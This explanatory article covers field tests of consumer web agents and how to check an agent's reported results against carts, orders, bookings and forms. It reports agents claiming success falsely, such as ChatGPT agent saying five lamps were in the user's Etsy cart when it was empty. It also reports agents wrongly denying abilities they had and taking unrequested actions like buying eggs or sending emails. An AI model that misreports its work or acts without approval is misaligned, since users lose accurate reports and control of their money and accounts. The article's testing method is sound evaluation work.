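# Field tests of consumer web agents: checking what the agent says it did against what happened

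## Consumer web agents and the claims they make about finished work

A consumer web agent is an AI product sold to the public that clicks, types and submits information on websites for its user. People give these agents errands like ordering groceries, booking a table or filling in a form, and the agent reports how the errand went when it stops. In 2025, a reporter for The Verge sent OpenAI's ChatGPT agent shopping on the marketplace Etsy. The agent said the items were in the cart, but the reporter's own cart did not contain them.

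Journalists and ordinary users found mismatches of this kind in field tests, which are trials of a released product on live websites, outside any benchmark. Judging such a test requires knowing roughly how the agent works, which browser it worked in, and what its closing message is based on.

### How an agent works through a website

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, is a simple example of a consumer web agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), its model takes in screenshots of a browser window and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, so it needs no special connection to a shop's software. A program sends the model a screenshot, together with the user's request and the steps taken so far. The model picks one action, such as clicking a certain button, and the program carries it out and sends back a screenshot of the result. This repeats until the model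 produces a message to the user instead of another action, at which point the agent stops.

Later products kept the loop and added to it. Besides a visual browser, ChatGPT agent had a text-only browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Google's auto browse, a Chrome feature, opens its own tabs and simulates mouse and keyboard input in them. Jacobs adds in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that users need not watch, because Chrome alerts them when the task is complete or needs their permission.

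That convenience makes the agent's last message important, because it may be the only part of the process that the user reads. The same model that chose the clicks writes this message, working from the same screenshots. The basic loop does not require the model to open the order history or wait for the merchant's email before it reports success, though some agents may do so on some tasks. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for its current remote agent, advises users to check the result before relying on it.

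### Whose browser, whose cart

Operator and ChatGPT agent each worked in a remote browser on a computer that OpenAI ran. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, which describes trying Operator on the day of its release, calls this one of Operator's main deficiencies, since the agent could use a web browser but "cannot use your web browser." When the columnist asked Operator to buy groceries on the delivery service Instacart, it began looking for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, though he shops in San Francisco. He ended up taking over the remote browser and logging in himself, and getting six bananas, a pack of seltzer and some raspberries into a cart took 15 minutes. Checking the price of an Uber took five minutes, most of it spent passing a phone number and a login code to the agent.

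Websites recognise returning customers by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and a new remote browser has none of the user's cookies. Shops commonly attach a signed-in customer's cart to the account and a guest's cart to the cookies. So a remote agent that shops as a guest fills a cart that exists only in its own browser, while one logged in to the user's account fills a cart that the user can open at home. ChatGPT agent let the user log in by taking control of the remote browser, and the cookies then persisted into later sessions, as OpenAI noted on its help page, *ChatGPT agent*. Two people could therefore give the same agent the same shopping task and have their items end up in different places, depending on whether they had logged in.

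Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Google's auto browse instead act inside the browser on the user's own device, where the logins already are. OpenAI advertised in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent would work "right in your own browser", and offered a logged-out mode for people who did not want the agent acting under their accounts. Auto browse can also sign in with saved passwords if the user lets it use Google Password Manager, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*.

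The model still runs on the company's servers in these products. A court has described the traffic for Comet, because Amazon sued Perplexity over it. On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated an injunction that would have barred Comet's agent from Amazon's site. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the court reasoned that the user accessed Amazon's servers, because information about the screen passed through the user's device to Perplexity and instructions came back the same way. The ruling concerned computer-fraud statutes at a preliminary stage, but it explains why a Comet order should appear in the customer's ordinary order history.

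Before the task starts, a tester has to establish which cookies and logins the agent will use, and the browser's location is only a clue. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, one of the newer products, runs on the user's machine but keeps its own browser state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A cart filled there as a guest may therefore not appear in the user's Chrome or Safari.

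### The products and what became of them

Five products recur in the published field tests, and OpenAI has withdrawn the three that it made.

| Product | Released | Browser it acts in | Latest known state, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 23, 2025 | Remote | Merged into ChatGPT agent in July 2025; its website has closed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | July 9, 2025; free to all from October 2, 2025 | The user's | Still receiving updates; browser control now requires credits |
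| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 17, 2025 | Remote | Withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work, which has a remote cloud browser |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | October 21, 2025 | The user's | Discontinued, with August 9, 2026 as the scheduled last day |
| Chrome auto browse (Google) | January 28, 2026 | The user's | Available to paying subscribers in some countries |

Comet's two release dates come from PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*, and the launch date of auto browse from SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). OpenAI gave Atlas users about a month's notice in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* and pointed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Atlas had never caught up with Comet, which had roughly 47 percent of agents' web traffic in May 2026 compared with 20.3 percent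 for Atlas, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*.

The two remaining agents have also changed. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported in September that Perplexity had put Comet's control of the browser behind paid "Computer credits", which annoyed subscribers. A month later the company was still updating the iPhone version, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*. Google has instead widened access to Chrome's auto browse feature. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, dates the latest expansion to early December, for subscribers in the United States and India.

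Because of this turnover, nobody can rerun a 2025 test of Operator or Atlas to see whether the error recurs, and testing the successor wouldn't settle that. OpenAI's documentation for the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work at one point ruled out signing in to any website, and shortly afterwards the browser could do it, as Notebookcheck reported. An errand involving the user's own account could therefore fail before that change and succeed after it for reasons that have little to do with the model. Field reports are of little use unless they give the date and the product name.

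### Setting the claim against the outcome

A completion claim is the agent's statement to the user that a task, or a named part of it, is done. The verified outcome is what happened according to a record outside the agent, such as the user's cart, an email from the merchant, a bank entry or the restaurant's reservation book. The agent may or may not claim completion, and the record may or may not confirm it, which gives four combinations.

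| | Verified outcome: done | Verified outcome: not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims it is done** | True completion claim | False completion claim |
| **Agent does not claim it is done** | Unreported success | Open failure |

An open failure wastes the user's time but does little other harm. Operator's trouble in Des Moines was an open failure, at least until the columnist stepped in, because the agent told him that the location was still wrong and that it had not been able to reach the store. Unreported success can do more harm, since a user who believes that a booking fell through may well book again. A false completion claim is harder to notice because it gives the user no reason to check, and the user may learn that there is no booking only on arriving at the restaurant.

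A case can go into the table only if the record shows both what the agent said it did and what happened. IBM's *Comet* describes a hands-on trial in July 2025 in which the tester asked Comet to reserve a table for herself and a friend, and it sent an email to a different contact. She does not report what the agent told her afterwards, so the case could be a false completion claim or a failure the agent reported, and it should count as neither.

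Whether the agent had permission for what it did is a separate question. An unrequested action is a purchase, deletion, message or submission that the user neither asked for nor approved, and it can accompany any of the four combinations. When Operator bought eggs that a journalist had asked it only to find, the purchase was unrequested regardless of how accurately Operator reported it. An agent can also stay within its instructions throughout and still misreport the result. A tester who combines the two problems into a single score for "bad behaviour" can't tell from that score which one happened.

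### Why a claim can be false without being a lie

Lying means asserting something one believes is untrue, usually to deceive. A field test shows the agent's message and the outcome, such as an empty cart, but not what led the model to produce the message. The term "false completion claim" ("false success" in some papers) therefore covers every case in which the record contradicts the claim, whatever the cause. The way these agents work suggests several ways they could make such a claim without intending to deceive.

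The agent may misread the page. In the Platformer test, the columnist sent Operator to his local grocery store, and it tried to enter the store's address as the delivery address. He noticed because he was watching. If Operator had instead mistaken a list of saved items for the cart on a task nobody watched, its report would have stated the mistake as fact.

The agent may also act in the wrong session. Its report can then be accurate about the browser it used, where the lamp is in the cart, but that cart belongs to an anonymous session on a remote computer. The claim still counts as false because the user asked for the lamp in their own cart. The remedy is to log in to the user's account, and a more perceptive model would not necessarily help.

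On long forms, an agent may make a different error and stop too early. McNeal reports that Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, had auto browse fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. Many forms that long end with a review page that shows all the answers and looks finished, although the applicant still has to press "submit".

The subtlest false claims arise when an agent assumes an action succeeded because it clicked the button. Suppose the agent clicks "Add to cart" on a shirt before choosing a size. The site shows a small notice and adds nothing. The agent's history now includes the click, and a model that writes its report from that history without opening the cart will say the shirt was added. This error is hard to spot from the log alone because every step in the log did take place.

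Hands-on articles seldom record enough to tell these causes apart, though the products themselves often did. According to OpenAI, screenshots from ChatGPT agent stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them. If the last screenshot shows the item in a cart, the wrong session is the most likely explanation. If none shows the cart, the agent probably based its claim only on its click. The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user asked ChatGPT Work why it would not operate a page after a manual login and received a fluent explanation about its "browser-control environment". That explanation may be right, but it is another generated message and needs checking as much as the first one did.

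### What the confirmation step is for

Besides the final report, companies rely on a confirmation step, where the agent should stop and ask before a consequential or hard-to-undo action. At the launch of Operator, OpenAI wrote that the agent "should ask for approval" before submitting an order or sending an email, and it trained ChatGPT agent to request permission for actions such as purchases. For its current cloud browser, OpenAI says the step covers actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting and does not count as that approval. Google built auto browse either to ask for confirmation before a purchase or a social media post or to leave the last step to the user. Jacobs reports that it stops before the final checkout.

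A model that has learned to ask for approval will not necessarily ask every time. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, records that checking out a cart required the user's input, but that the agent could in some cases carry on when a user did not respond to its request for feedback. *Comet*, the entry on Perplexity's browser, says the researchers had not seen it ask for approval in any situation. They may not have tried a task that would make it ask, and Perplexity may have changed the product since.

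A confirmation step offers little protection against a false completion claim, even when it works perfectly. Adding an item to a cart costs nothing and is easy to reverse, so an agent has no reason to ask first, and the user first hears about the cart in the closing message. An agent does ask before making a booking, but at that point the user learns only that it is about to submit the reservation. The user still has to check afterward whether the restaurant has a table in their name.

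## Checking carts and orders

A shopping errand leaves evidence outside the agent at different times. The cart changes within minutes, the merchant's email and the entry on the card statement usually come after the order is placed, and the goods may take days to arrive. A tester who checks these in sequence can find where the agent's account first differs from what happened.

### The order of the checks

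Before the agent starts, the tester should open the shop on their own device, sign in and note what is already in the cart, because an item left over from last week could be mistaken for one the agent added. The tester should also write down what would count as completing the task. "Fill my cart" and "order my groceries" are different tasks, but some published reviews treat them as the same.

When the agent stops, the tester saves its final message word for word, with the time. The exact wording matters because "I added the lamps to your cart" and "I added the lamps to a cart" may deserve different verdicts. The conversation may also disappear later. While testing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a reporter for The Verge left the browser tab for a while and returned to find the conversation gone from both the screen and the chat history.

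Next, before asking the agent anything else, the tester opens the shop from their own device and account. If the task was to fill a cart, this check is nearly enough to show whether the agent did it. For an order, the tester also needs the order history, because an empty cart could mean either that the order went through or that the agent never added anything.

The tester should next read the merchant's email in their own inbox. OpenAI lists package tracking through a connected email account as one use of its current cloud browser, but an agent's summary of an email is not independent evidence of what happened. The tester should then check the card entry, followed by the delivery.

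### Five lamps on Etsy

The Verge's test shows why the second check matters. The outlet paid $200 for a month of ChatGPT Pro and tried the agent the day after its release. The reporter clicked one of the product's example tasks, finding a lamp on Etsy, which filled in a detailed prompt for a "Japanese-inspired vintage-style samsara lamp" under $200 with free shipping. The agent was to add the best five options to "my cart" and provide a link to each. The phrase "my cart" came from OpenAI's own example, so the reporter did not set the agent an unfair task.

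The agent worked for 50 minutes. A small window listed its steps as it went, including going to Etsy, waiting for the site to load, setting the price filter and checking shipping details. The agent also filtered for vintage lamps, although the prompt was for "vintage-style" lamps.

The agent wrote in its closing message, "I added all five lamps to your Etsy cart". It gave the total as around $825 and suggested going to the Etsy cart to compare the lamps side by side. The reporter opened Etsy on their own computer and found the cart empty. The agent had provided links to all five lamps, so the reporter could still have added them by hand.

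According to the reporter, ChatGPT agent neither controlled the reporter's browser nor had access to the reporter's logins, so it had "possibly added some lamps to the cart of a virtual PC", where the reporter couldn't get at them. This is plausible if the agent was shopping as a guest. The total also fits, since $825 for five lamps averages $165 each, which is under the $200 limit. But the agent could have reached the same total by adding up prices from the listings it had viewed, so the total doesn't show that a cart with five lamps ever existed.

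Checking the cart page in the agent's own browser would probably have settled this, but The Verge's article doesn't mention anyone doing so. OpenAI let users take control of that browser, so a tester in the same position could open Etsy's cart page there. The tester would have to save their own screenshot, because OpenAI says ChatGPT agent captures none while the user has control.

The claims in the agent's message need separate verdicts. Five lamps costing about $825 may well have been in some cart, but this is unverified. They were not in the reporter's cart, so the agent was wrong to say they were and to suggest comparing them there. A score sheet for this test should show the links as delivered, the cart as a false completion claim, and the cause as unknown.

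Even if the agent correctly described the cart in its own session, its message misleads the user. It refers to "your Etsy cart" without hinting at another cart, and the user knows of only one. The agent could easily have said that the lamps were in a guest cart in its own browser and that the user should log in there or use the links.

The same thing could happen today with OpenAI's cloud browser, which also keeps its own cookies. Anyone repeating the lamp task with it should run it twice, once as a guest and once signed in to the shop. If the lamps reach the user's cart only in the signed-in run, the browser's separate session is very likely why they were missing from the guest run. If they are missing both times, the tester should suspect that the agent never added them.

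### The flowers the agent said it could not order

The same reporter then saw the opposite error. The agent had just refused to set up a monthly bank transfer. When the reporter asked which transactions it could handle, it listed everyday purchases such as groceries, household goods and travel bookings. So the reporter asked it to find the cheapest and biggest bouquets that could be delivered to a friend in Colorado by Saturday.

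This was the conversation that vanished. The reporter asked again in the same words and almost at once got four options and an offer to help place an order. When the reporter chose a local florist from the list, the agent said it couldn't directly access the florist's website without the exact address. It then said it couldn't place the order. When questioned further, it said it had no access to payment and couldn't log in to other sites, and in the end that it couldn't type, click buttons or fill out card forms for the user.

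No flowers were on their way and the agent never claimed otherwise, so this was an open failure. But the agent was wrong about its own abilities. ChatGPT agent was designed to click and type on websites, and according to its log, it did so for most of an hour during the Etsy task. The reporter, who had once worked as a personal assistant, remarked that an assistant who couldn't carry out a transaction would have lost the job. A user who believed the agent's denial would have concluded that the product could not do something OpenAI was advertising.

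Another possible explanation is that the second conversation ran without agent mode. Users had to switch the mode on, and the reporter had done so at the start of the test by typing "/agent", but the article doesn't say whether the reporter did it again after the conversation vanished. If not, most of the denials were correct, because ordinary ChatGPT at the time could search the web but couldn't operate a florist's order form. This would also fit the speed of the reply, though the reporter guessed that the agent had already done the research in the first conversation. The article doesn't establish which explanation is right, which is a good reason for testers to record the mode as well as the product and the date.

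A tester can check an agent's claim that it cannot do something much like a claim of success, by trying the same kind of action in a new session and at another shop. Sometimes the agent really cannot do it. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon* had seen reports that Amazon had banned shopping agents. The reviewer asked for dental chews for a puppy and found that ChatGPT agent could do nothing on the site. It had earlier bought cinema tickets for the reviewer, so the problem was specific to Amazon.

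### Paying for toothpaste that was out of stock

The Verge's reporter could answer the main question by opening one web page. In an earlier test by TechCrunch, in December 2024, the records arrived hours apart and the first was misleading. TechCrunch was testing Buy with Pro, a shopping agent that Perplexity had released to paying subscribers in the United States in mid-November, months before Comet.

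How-To Geek's *Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent Proves Unreliable in Early Tests* recounts how a TechCrunch reporter chose a tube of Crest toothpaste from Walmart and checked out without leaving Perplexity's app. The reporter's bank statement showed a payment to Perplexity's agent, not Walmart. Three hours later, Perplexity emailed to say that its agent couldn't buy the toothpaste because Walmart had sold out. The reporter tried again the next day and received a confirmation after eight hours.

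According to How-To Geek, the customer paid Perplexity for the item and authorised the agent to buy it, which the agent might not do for hours. The product listings came from data Perplexity had collected from the shops earlier, so the app could offer something no longer in stock. Perplexity also told TechCrunch that there was human oversight "providing occasional support", so the software might not have completed a successful order alone.

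The payee's name showed that the money had gone to the agent's own company, so the payment proved only that the customer had funded an attempt. Someone who saw the charge on the bank statement and checked no further would have recorded a successful purchase, because money had left the account for the right product at what looked like the end of a normal checkout.

Whether this counts as a false completion claim depends on what the checkout screen said, and How-To Geek's account doesn't give the wording. TechCrunch's reporter wrote only of having "(seemingly)" bought the toothpaste. Perplexity itself eventually reported the failure, so the safest label is an open failure with a three-hour delay. Until then, the user had good reason to think the toothpaste was on its way. A tester can record both the apparent success and the later failure by noting the verdict twice, once when the agent or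 app first appears to have finished and again after a fixed time, such as a day.

The second tube also calls for some caution, because the confirmation came from Perplexity, which also made the purchase. An email from Walmart would have been better evidence, but How-To Geek doesn't mention one or say whether the toothpaste arrived.

### Groceries, pizza and who paid

In most of the published ChatGPT agent tests from 2025, the agent did the shopping and left the payment to the human. This limits what the tests can show, because a reviewer who types in a card number sees the checkout page and will usually know whether the order went through without relying on the agent's message. The agent has little chance to make a false claim about an order the user submitted.

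The best-documented success is a pizza order. In *I Had ChatGPT Order Me a Pizza. This Could Change Everything*, Khan describes asking ChatGPT agent for a Margherita from a pizzeria near CNET's New York office. Khan watched the agent take six minutes to open the restaurant's site, find the pizza, add it to the cart and go to the checkout. Khan then entered the address and card details. The delivery driver called about half an hour later, and the pizza was "delicious". Few of the other reviews follow an order through to delivery.

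Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, ran a test that was easier to score because he could compare the cart with a written list. He gave ChatGPT agent an image of a shopping list with 16 items marked in red. It copied 15 items correctly and missed the onions. Given the same list a month earlier, Operator had read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15", left out the Cheerios and included several extra items. Even after Lee corrected these mistakes, it got only 13 of the 16 items into the cart.

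After six minutes, the agent told Lee that every item required signing in to an account with the grocery chain Harris Teeter, and that its browser had blocked the login page for security reasons. The agent reported this failure openly, and its explanation seems to have been right. Harris Teeter belongs to Kroger, so its login form is on Kroger's site, and an error message showed that a safety check had rejected that address as irrelevant to the conversation. Lee said he wanted to log in, then entered his password, and the agent ordered the groceries. He reports that all 15 items went into the cart. He doesn't say whether he entered a payment card or the shop had one on file, and he doesn't describe the delivery.

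The missing onions are minor, but they show that a genuine order can still be the wrong one. Harris Teeter's confirmation email could have listed all 15 items accurately without showing that anything had been left out. The tester has to compare the order with the original list to catch the omission, because the agent's copy already lacks the onions.

Other reviews describe orders that may never have been placed. Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025) says near the top that the reviewer let ChatGPT "order my groceries". The agent was asked to buy the ingredients for a homemade pizza from Walmart. The reviewer took over for about ten seconds to get past an anti-bot screen, and the agent filled the cart within four minutes. At the checkout it handed back control for another anti-bot check, the login and the payment. The reviewer decided not to log in, so the groceries were never ordered.

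Android Authority's article exaggerated what happened, but the agent did nothing wrong. The reviewer watched the cart fill up in the remote browser, so filling a cart there counts as a success, but ordering remains untested. Without a login, the groceries presumably wouldn't have appeared in the reviewer's own Walmart account, just as the lamps didn't appear in the Etsy cart. Unlike in the Etsy case, though, the article doesn't describe the agent telling the reviewer to look for them there.

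Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house* reports three attempts, each ending with the agent handing over to the reviewer at the payment page. The first took 15 to 20 minutes, and the agent added chicken wings to the Domino's basket to reach a minimum order value the reviewer had never come across. For the third, the reviewer named a restaurant, and the agent searched the restaurant's own site, Google and Deliveroo before finding it on Uber Eats. According to the article, the agent "did eventually get there" each time, but the reviewer never mentions paying for the food or eating it.

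In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks*, another reviewer asked the agent for a chicken Caesar wrap and a lemonade from the delivery service DoorDash. The reviewer writes that the agent "ordered my lunch" and then handed over control when it was time to pay and enter the address, so nobody had placed the order yet. The reviewer also used the agent to find a Labubu, a collectible toy, and took control of its browser to complete the purchase, though it's unclear from the article whether the toy arrived. Counting successful orders by a review's wording would therefore include the unpaid lunch and groceries that nobody bought.

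Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT can now buy things using your credit card*, reported in November that OpenAI had added credit and debit card purchases to ChatGPT for Pro subscribers in the United States who are over 18. Users who no longer fill in the payment form have one fewer chance to notice a mistake like the chicken wings, so reading the confirmation request matters more. OpenAI advises users of its cloud browser to check the website, the item and any price in that request before agreeing.

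### What each kind of evidence proves

A tester can check an agent's claim about the cart by looking at the user's cart, but needs the merchant's record to check a claim that the agent placed an order.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | What the agent claimed, and when | Whether any of it happened |
| The cart in the user's own account | Which items are there, in what quantity and at what price | Whether anyone has ordered them; if the cart is empty, why |
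| The merchant's order history or email | That the merchant has an order for the listed items | Whether the list matches the request, and whether the goods will come |
| The card entry | Who charged or reserved money on the card, and how much | What the money was for, and whether the shop has the order |
| The delivery | Which goods arrived, and when | How much of the work the agent did |

The card entry is the easiest of these to misread. A payment can appear without a purchase, as in TechCrunch's toothpaste test. A purchase may also not appear on the card at first, because some shops charge only when they ship the goods, so a missing entry on the first day is weak evidence that no order was placed.

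Banks can also interfere with orders. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test around Black Friday 2026 in which the advertising agency Dentsu gave a credit card to two newer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot. The agents placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand before the test could continue. An ordinary user who trusted the agent and stopped watching might have missed such an alert.

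The card entry is good evidence of the amount charged. In two cases in the Dentsu test, the agents paid a different price from the one on the page. An agent that copied its total from the product page would have reported the wrong amount in those cases. Operator also reported the wrong total for the eggs it bought without being asked.

Delivery is the strongest evidence that a purchase worked, but a missing delivery is only weak evidence that the agent lied or failed. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes giving Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, with delivery due by November 23. Muse asked for approval before completing purchases. It bought five items but reached a dead end 11 times while finalising purchases. For example, it tried and failed three times to buy a skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, and bought from Sephora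 instead.

Two of the five items arrived by the November 23 deadline and two came a day later. The fifth still hadn't arrived when Reuters published its account on November 30. Muse completed the task if it was only to buy five presents, but if they also had to arrive by the deadline, it succeeded with two. The tester has to decide before the test whether the deadline is part of the task, since a late parcel could be the fault of the shop or the carrier. The missing parcel doesn't show that Muse failed to place the order. Someone would have to check the shop's own record, and if the order is there, the shop is the one to ask about the parcel.

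## Checking reservations, bookings and forms

A shopper can open a cart and see what is in it, but with a reservation the business keeps the record. A restaurant may have the wrong date, branch or party size, and any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. With a form, the tester has to check whether the agent submitted it and whether the recipient got it.

### Comparing a booking field by field

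An agent that reports "Your table is booked for Thursday at 7 pm" is making at least three claims: that a booking exists, that it is for Thursday, and that it is for 7 pm. A tester who checks only whether the restaurant sent a confirmation has checked only the first claim. Small error rates also add up across the details. If an agent got each of six details right 97 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all six right in only about 83 percent of bookings.

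The tester should therefore write down every detail before starting and compare each one with the venue's own record afterwards.

| Detail | What can go wrong | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Right name, wrong branch or city | Address in the venue's confirmation |
| Date and time | The agent takes a free slot in place of the requested one | Venue's confirmation |
| Number of people | The booking form keeps its default number | Venue's confirmation |
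| Name and contact details | A mistyped email address sends the confirmation to a stranger | The venue, by phone |
| Status | The user is on a waiting list, or the venue has yet to accept | Wording of the confirmation, or the user's account with the booking service |
| Terms | A deposit, cancellation fee or time limit the user didn't know about | Venue's confirmation and the card entry |

Even the city needs checking. Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* describes a search for a restaurant table in Tucson that Comet began by looking in the Caribbean.

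Testers can easily overlook a reservation's status. The writer Brian Solis asked Atlas for tables at the hottest restaurants in New York, giving it his party size and time windows for lunch and dinner. When Atlas couldn't book, it sensibly added him to waiting lists and notifications. But an email about a waiting list can contain the same restaurant, date and party size as a confirmation, so a tester who skims it could mistake it for one.

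A missing confirmation email is weak evidence that a booking failed, because the agent may have mistyped the address or the venue may send text messages instead. Checking the user's account with a booking service helps only if the agent was logged in to it, because a booking made as a guest doesn't appear there. If the email and the account don't settle whether the booking exists, the tester has to contact the venue.

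The verdict then depends on what the agent wrote. If the user asked for Thursday and the restaurant has the booking under Friday, an agent that reports a Thursday table has made a false completion claim, even though a real booking exists. If the agent reports that Thursday was full and that it booked Friday instead, its report is accurate, and the Thursday task is an open failure. The Friday booking is also an unrequested action unless the user had agreed to another day. On a score sheet with only a "Booked?" column, both cases would count as successes.

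### Airport parking for the wrong dates

In July 2025, a TechCrunch reporter asked Comet to find and book affordable airport parking. Comet found a suitable car park, filled in the booking form with the wrong dates, and asked the reporter to review the details and check out. It later told the reporter that the requested dates "were booked", but still asked the reporter to complete the checkout. It made the same error at a second location. heise online's *Perplexity's own browser "Comet" with integrated AI agents now available*, which retells the test, adds that Comet kept to the wrong dates even though the user had said that the dates could not change.

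Comet may have used "booked" to mean that it had reserved a space for the reporter on the right dates, which would be a false completion claim, or that other customers had taken all the spaces, which would be its explanation for not reserving one. The second reading is much more likely, because an agent that had just reserved the right dates would have no reason to press for payment on the wrong ones. The journalist at heise online also read it this way, writing that, according to Comet, the spaces were already occupied. That is an interpretation of the same test and adds no new evidence about what happened.

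On this reading, Comet never claimed to have booked the parking. It entered the wrong date and asked the reporter to finish the booking, and the reporter caught the error at the confirmation step. The score sheet should record an open failure with a date error.

Comet could still have made a narrower false claim. If it wrote something like "I've entered your dates" when it asked for the review, it misreported a named part of the task. Scoring that part would require Comet's exact message, which is another reason to save every message, not just the last one.

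Comet's claim about availability needs a separate check. A tester can enter the right dates on the car park's website and see whether it offers a space. If it does, the agent gave a false reason for not finishing, much as ChatGPT agent may have done when it said it couldn't order flowers. If it doesn't, the obstacle was real, but the agent should have reported that the dates were full before choosing others.

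The cause of the wrong dates is also uncertain. The writer at heise online concluded that the AI "was obviously hallucinating". That may be right, but the page could show the same result if the booking form jumped to the next free dates and the agent didn't notice. The error recurred at the second location, which makes an isolated slip less likely, but this is weaker evidence than a fresh test would give because the agent presumably still had the first attempt in its history.

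If the reporter had paid without checking the details, the car park would probably have sent a genuine confirmation for the wrong dates, and a tester who looked only for an email would have recorded a success. Short retellings can suggest the opposite error. PPC Land's *perplexity launches comet ai browser for 200 max subscribers* reports that Comet struggles with "accurate date entry and booking confirmations" for airport parking, which could lead a reader to think that Comet had confirmed a booking that didn't exist.

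### Restaurant tables, with and without a confirmation

Comet did better with a restaurant booking in Bristol. In Tom's Guide's *I just tried Perplexity's new Comet AI browser*, the reviewer asked it to find a well-reviewed, fairly affordable vegetarian restaurant and book a table for "next Thursday at 7 pm". Comet tried restaurants one by one, starting with the best match, until it found one with a table, then asked whether to book it. The reviewer agreed, gave a phone number and an email address, and received a booking confirmation by email.

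The email is good evidence that Comet made a booking, but weaker evidence that the booking was right, because the article doesn't report the email's details. The prompt didn't give the number of people, so Comet may have asked for it or may have left the form's default. The date was also ambiguous, since "next Thursday" means the coming Thursday to some people and the one after that to others. The score sheet should therefore show the booking as verified and the party size and date as unverified.

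In Tom's Guide's *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings*, the reviewer again wanted a table in Bristol and again gave no party size. Before starting, ChatGPT agent asked how many people were coming and whether they had dietary restrictions. The reviewer said three people, one of them gluten-free, and two minutes later the agent offered three restaurants with tables available at the right time. The article says only in general terms that the user then adds contact details and confirms the booking. It doesn't mention an email from a restaurant, so it is better evidence of a good search than of a completed reservation.

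A second Tom's Guide review of Comet, *I just put Perplexity's AI Comet browser to the test*, has the same gap. The reviewer asked for a table near home at 7 pm on Friday, and Comet completed the reservation after asking whether to proceed, but the article doesn't describe any confirmation from the restaurant.

In *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*, Nicoud, an IBM staff writer, was also impressed when Comet acted on instructions as broad as "find a restaurant and book it". In the same trial, a later request for a table ended with an email to the wrong contact. She doesn't mention confirmations either for the bookings that appeared to go well, so her article doesn't show what the restaurants had on record. Comet also emailed her husband from her Gmail account, and she found no way to tell that she hadn't written the message herself. If an agent emails a restaurant to ask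 for a table, the user's sent folder shows the request, but only the restaurant's reply shows whether it has a table.

Some reported bookings were never completed. Schmitt-Bush (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent isn't magic*, asked ChatGPT agent to book a table at VICE, a restaurant in Buffalo with online reservations. The agent needed four attempts to pick the right time from a drop-down menu, and it fiddled with checkboxes instead of filling in the required phone number. It spent eight minutes trying to work around the missing number before asking for it. Schmitt-Bush writes that he got his reservation "or would have", had he given the number. The caption under the final screenshot nonetheless describes the agent as finalising the booking, so a reader relying on the captions would count a reservation that VICE never received.

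The agent had already reported failing to book a table at a breakfast diner in the same city. It found that the diner took no online reservations and concluded that the only way to book was to call. A tester should record such an explanation and check it on the restaurant's site, because correctly identifying an impossible task helps the user more than giving up on a possible one.

It may also be unclear whether the agent booked before or after the user approved. In TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome*, the reviewer asked Google's Gemini Spark to plan a day out for two adults and two toddlers. According to the review, Spark found a restaurant and reserved a table, prepared the purchase of museum tickets and asked the reviewer to approve the bookings. If the restaurant already had the reservation by then, the approval came too late for the table. Comparing the times of the restaurant's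 confirmation and the approval request would show which came first.

ChatGPT can also hand the user to a booking service without clicking through a website. OpenAI's *Restaurant reservation conversion spec* describes a "Reserve" button, available to approved partners in a beta programme, that opens the booking service's own window inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT must pass along an identifier for the restaurant and may add its name, picture and address. The specification lists no date, time or party size, so a user who has already typed these into the chat should check them again in the window. OpenAI recommends that partners add a separate tool for reservation confirmation but doesn't require it. Where a partner has left it out, the booking service's window or email is a safer record than a message from ChatGPT.

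A tester who doesn't know what a finished booking looks like on a service can make one by hand first. For example, Google tells people who reserve OpenTable restaurants through Google Maps to expect a page that confirms the reservation. If the agent's last screenshot shows a filled-in form instead, the agent probably stopped too early.

### Following a form to its recipient

Companies promote form filling as an everyday use of these agents. When Google launched auto browse, a product director said testers had used it for "scheduling appointments, filling out tedious online forms" and other chores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google warns in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that the feature may misunderstand a website and click the wrong link or button. On a form, clicking the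 wrong button can send a draft instead of saving it.

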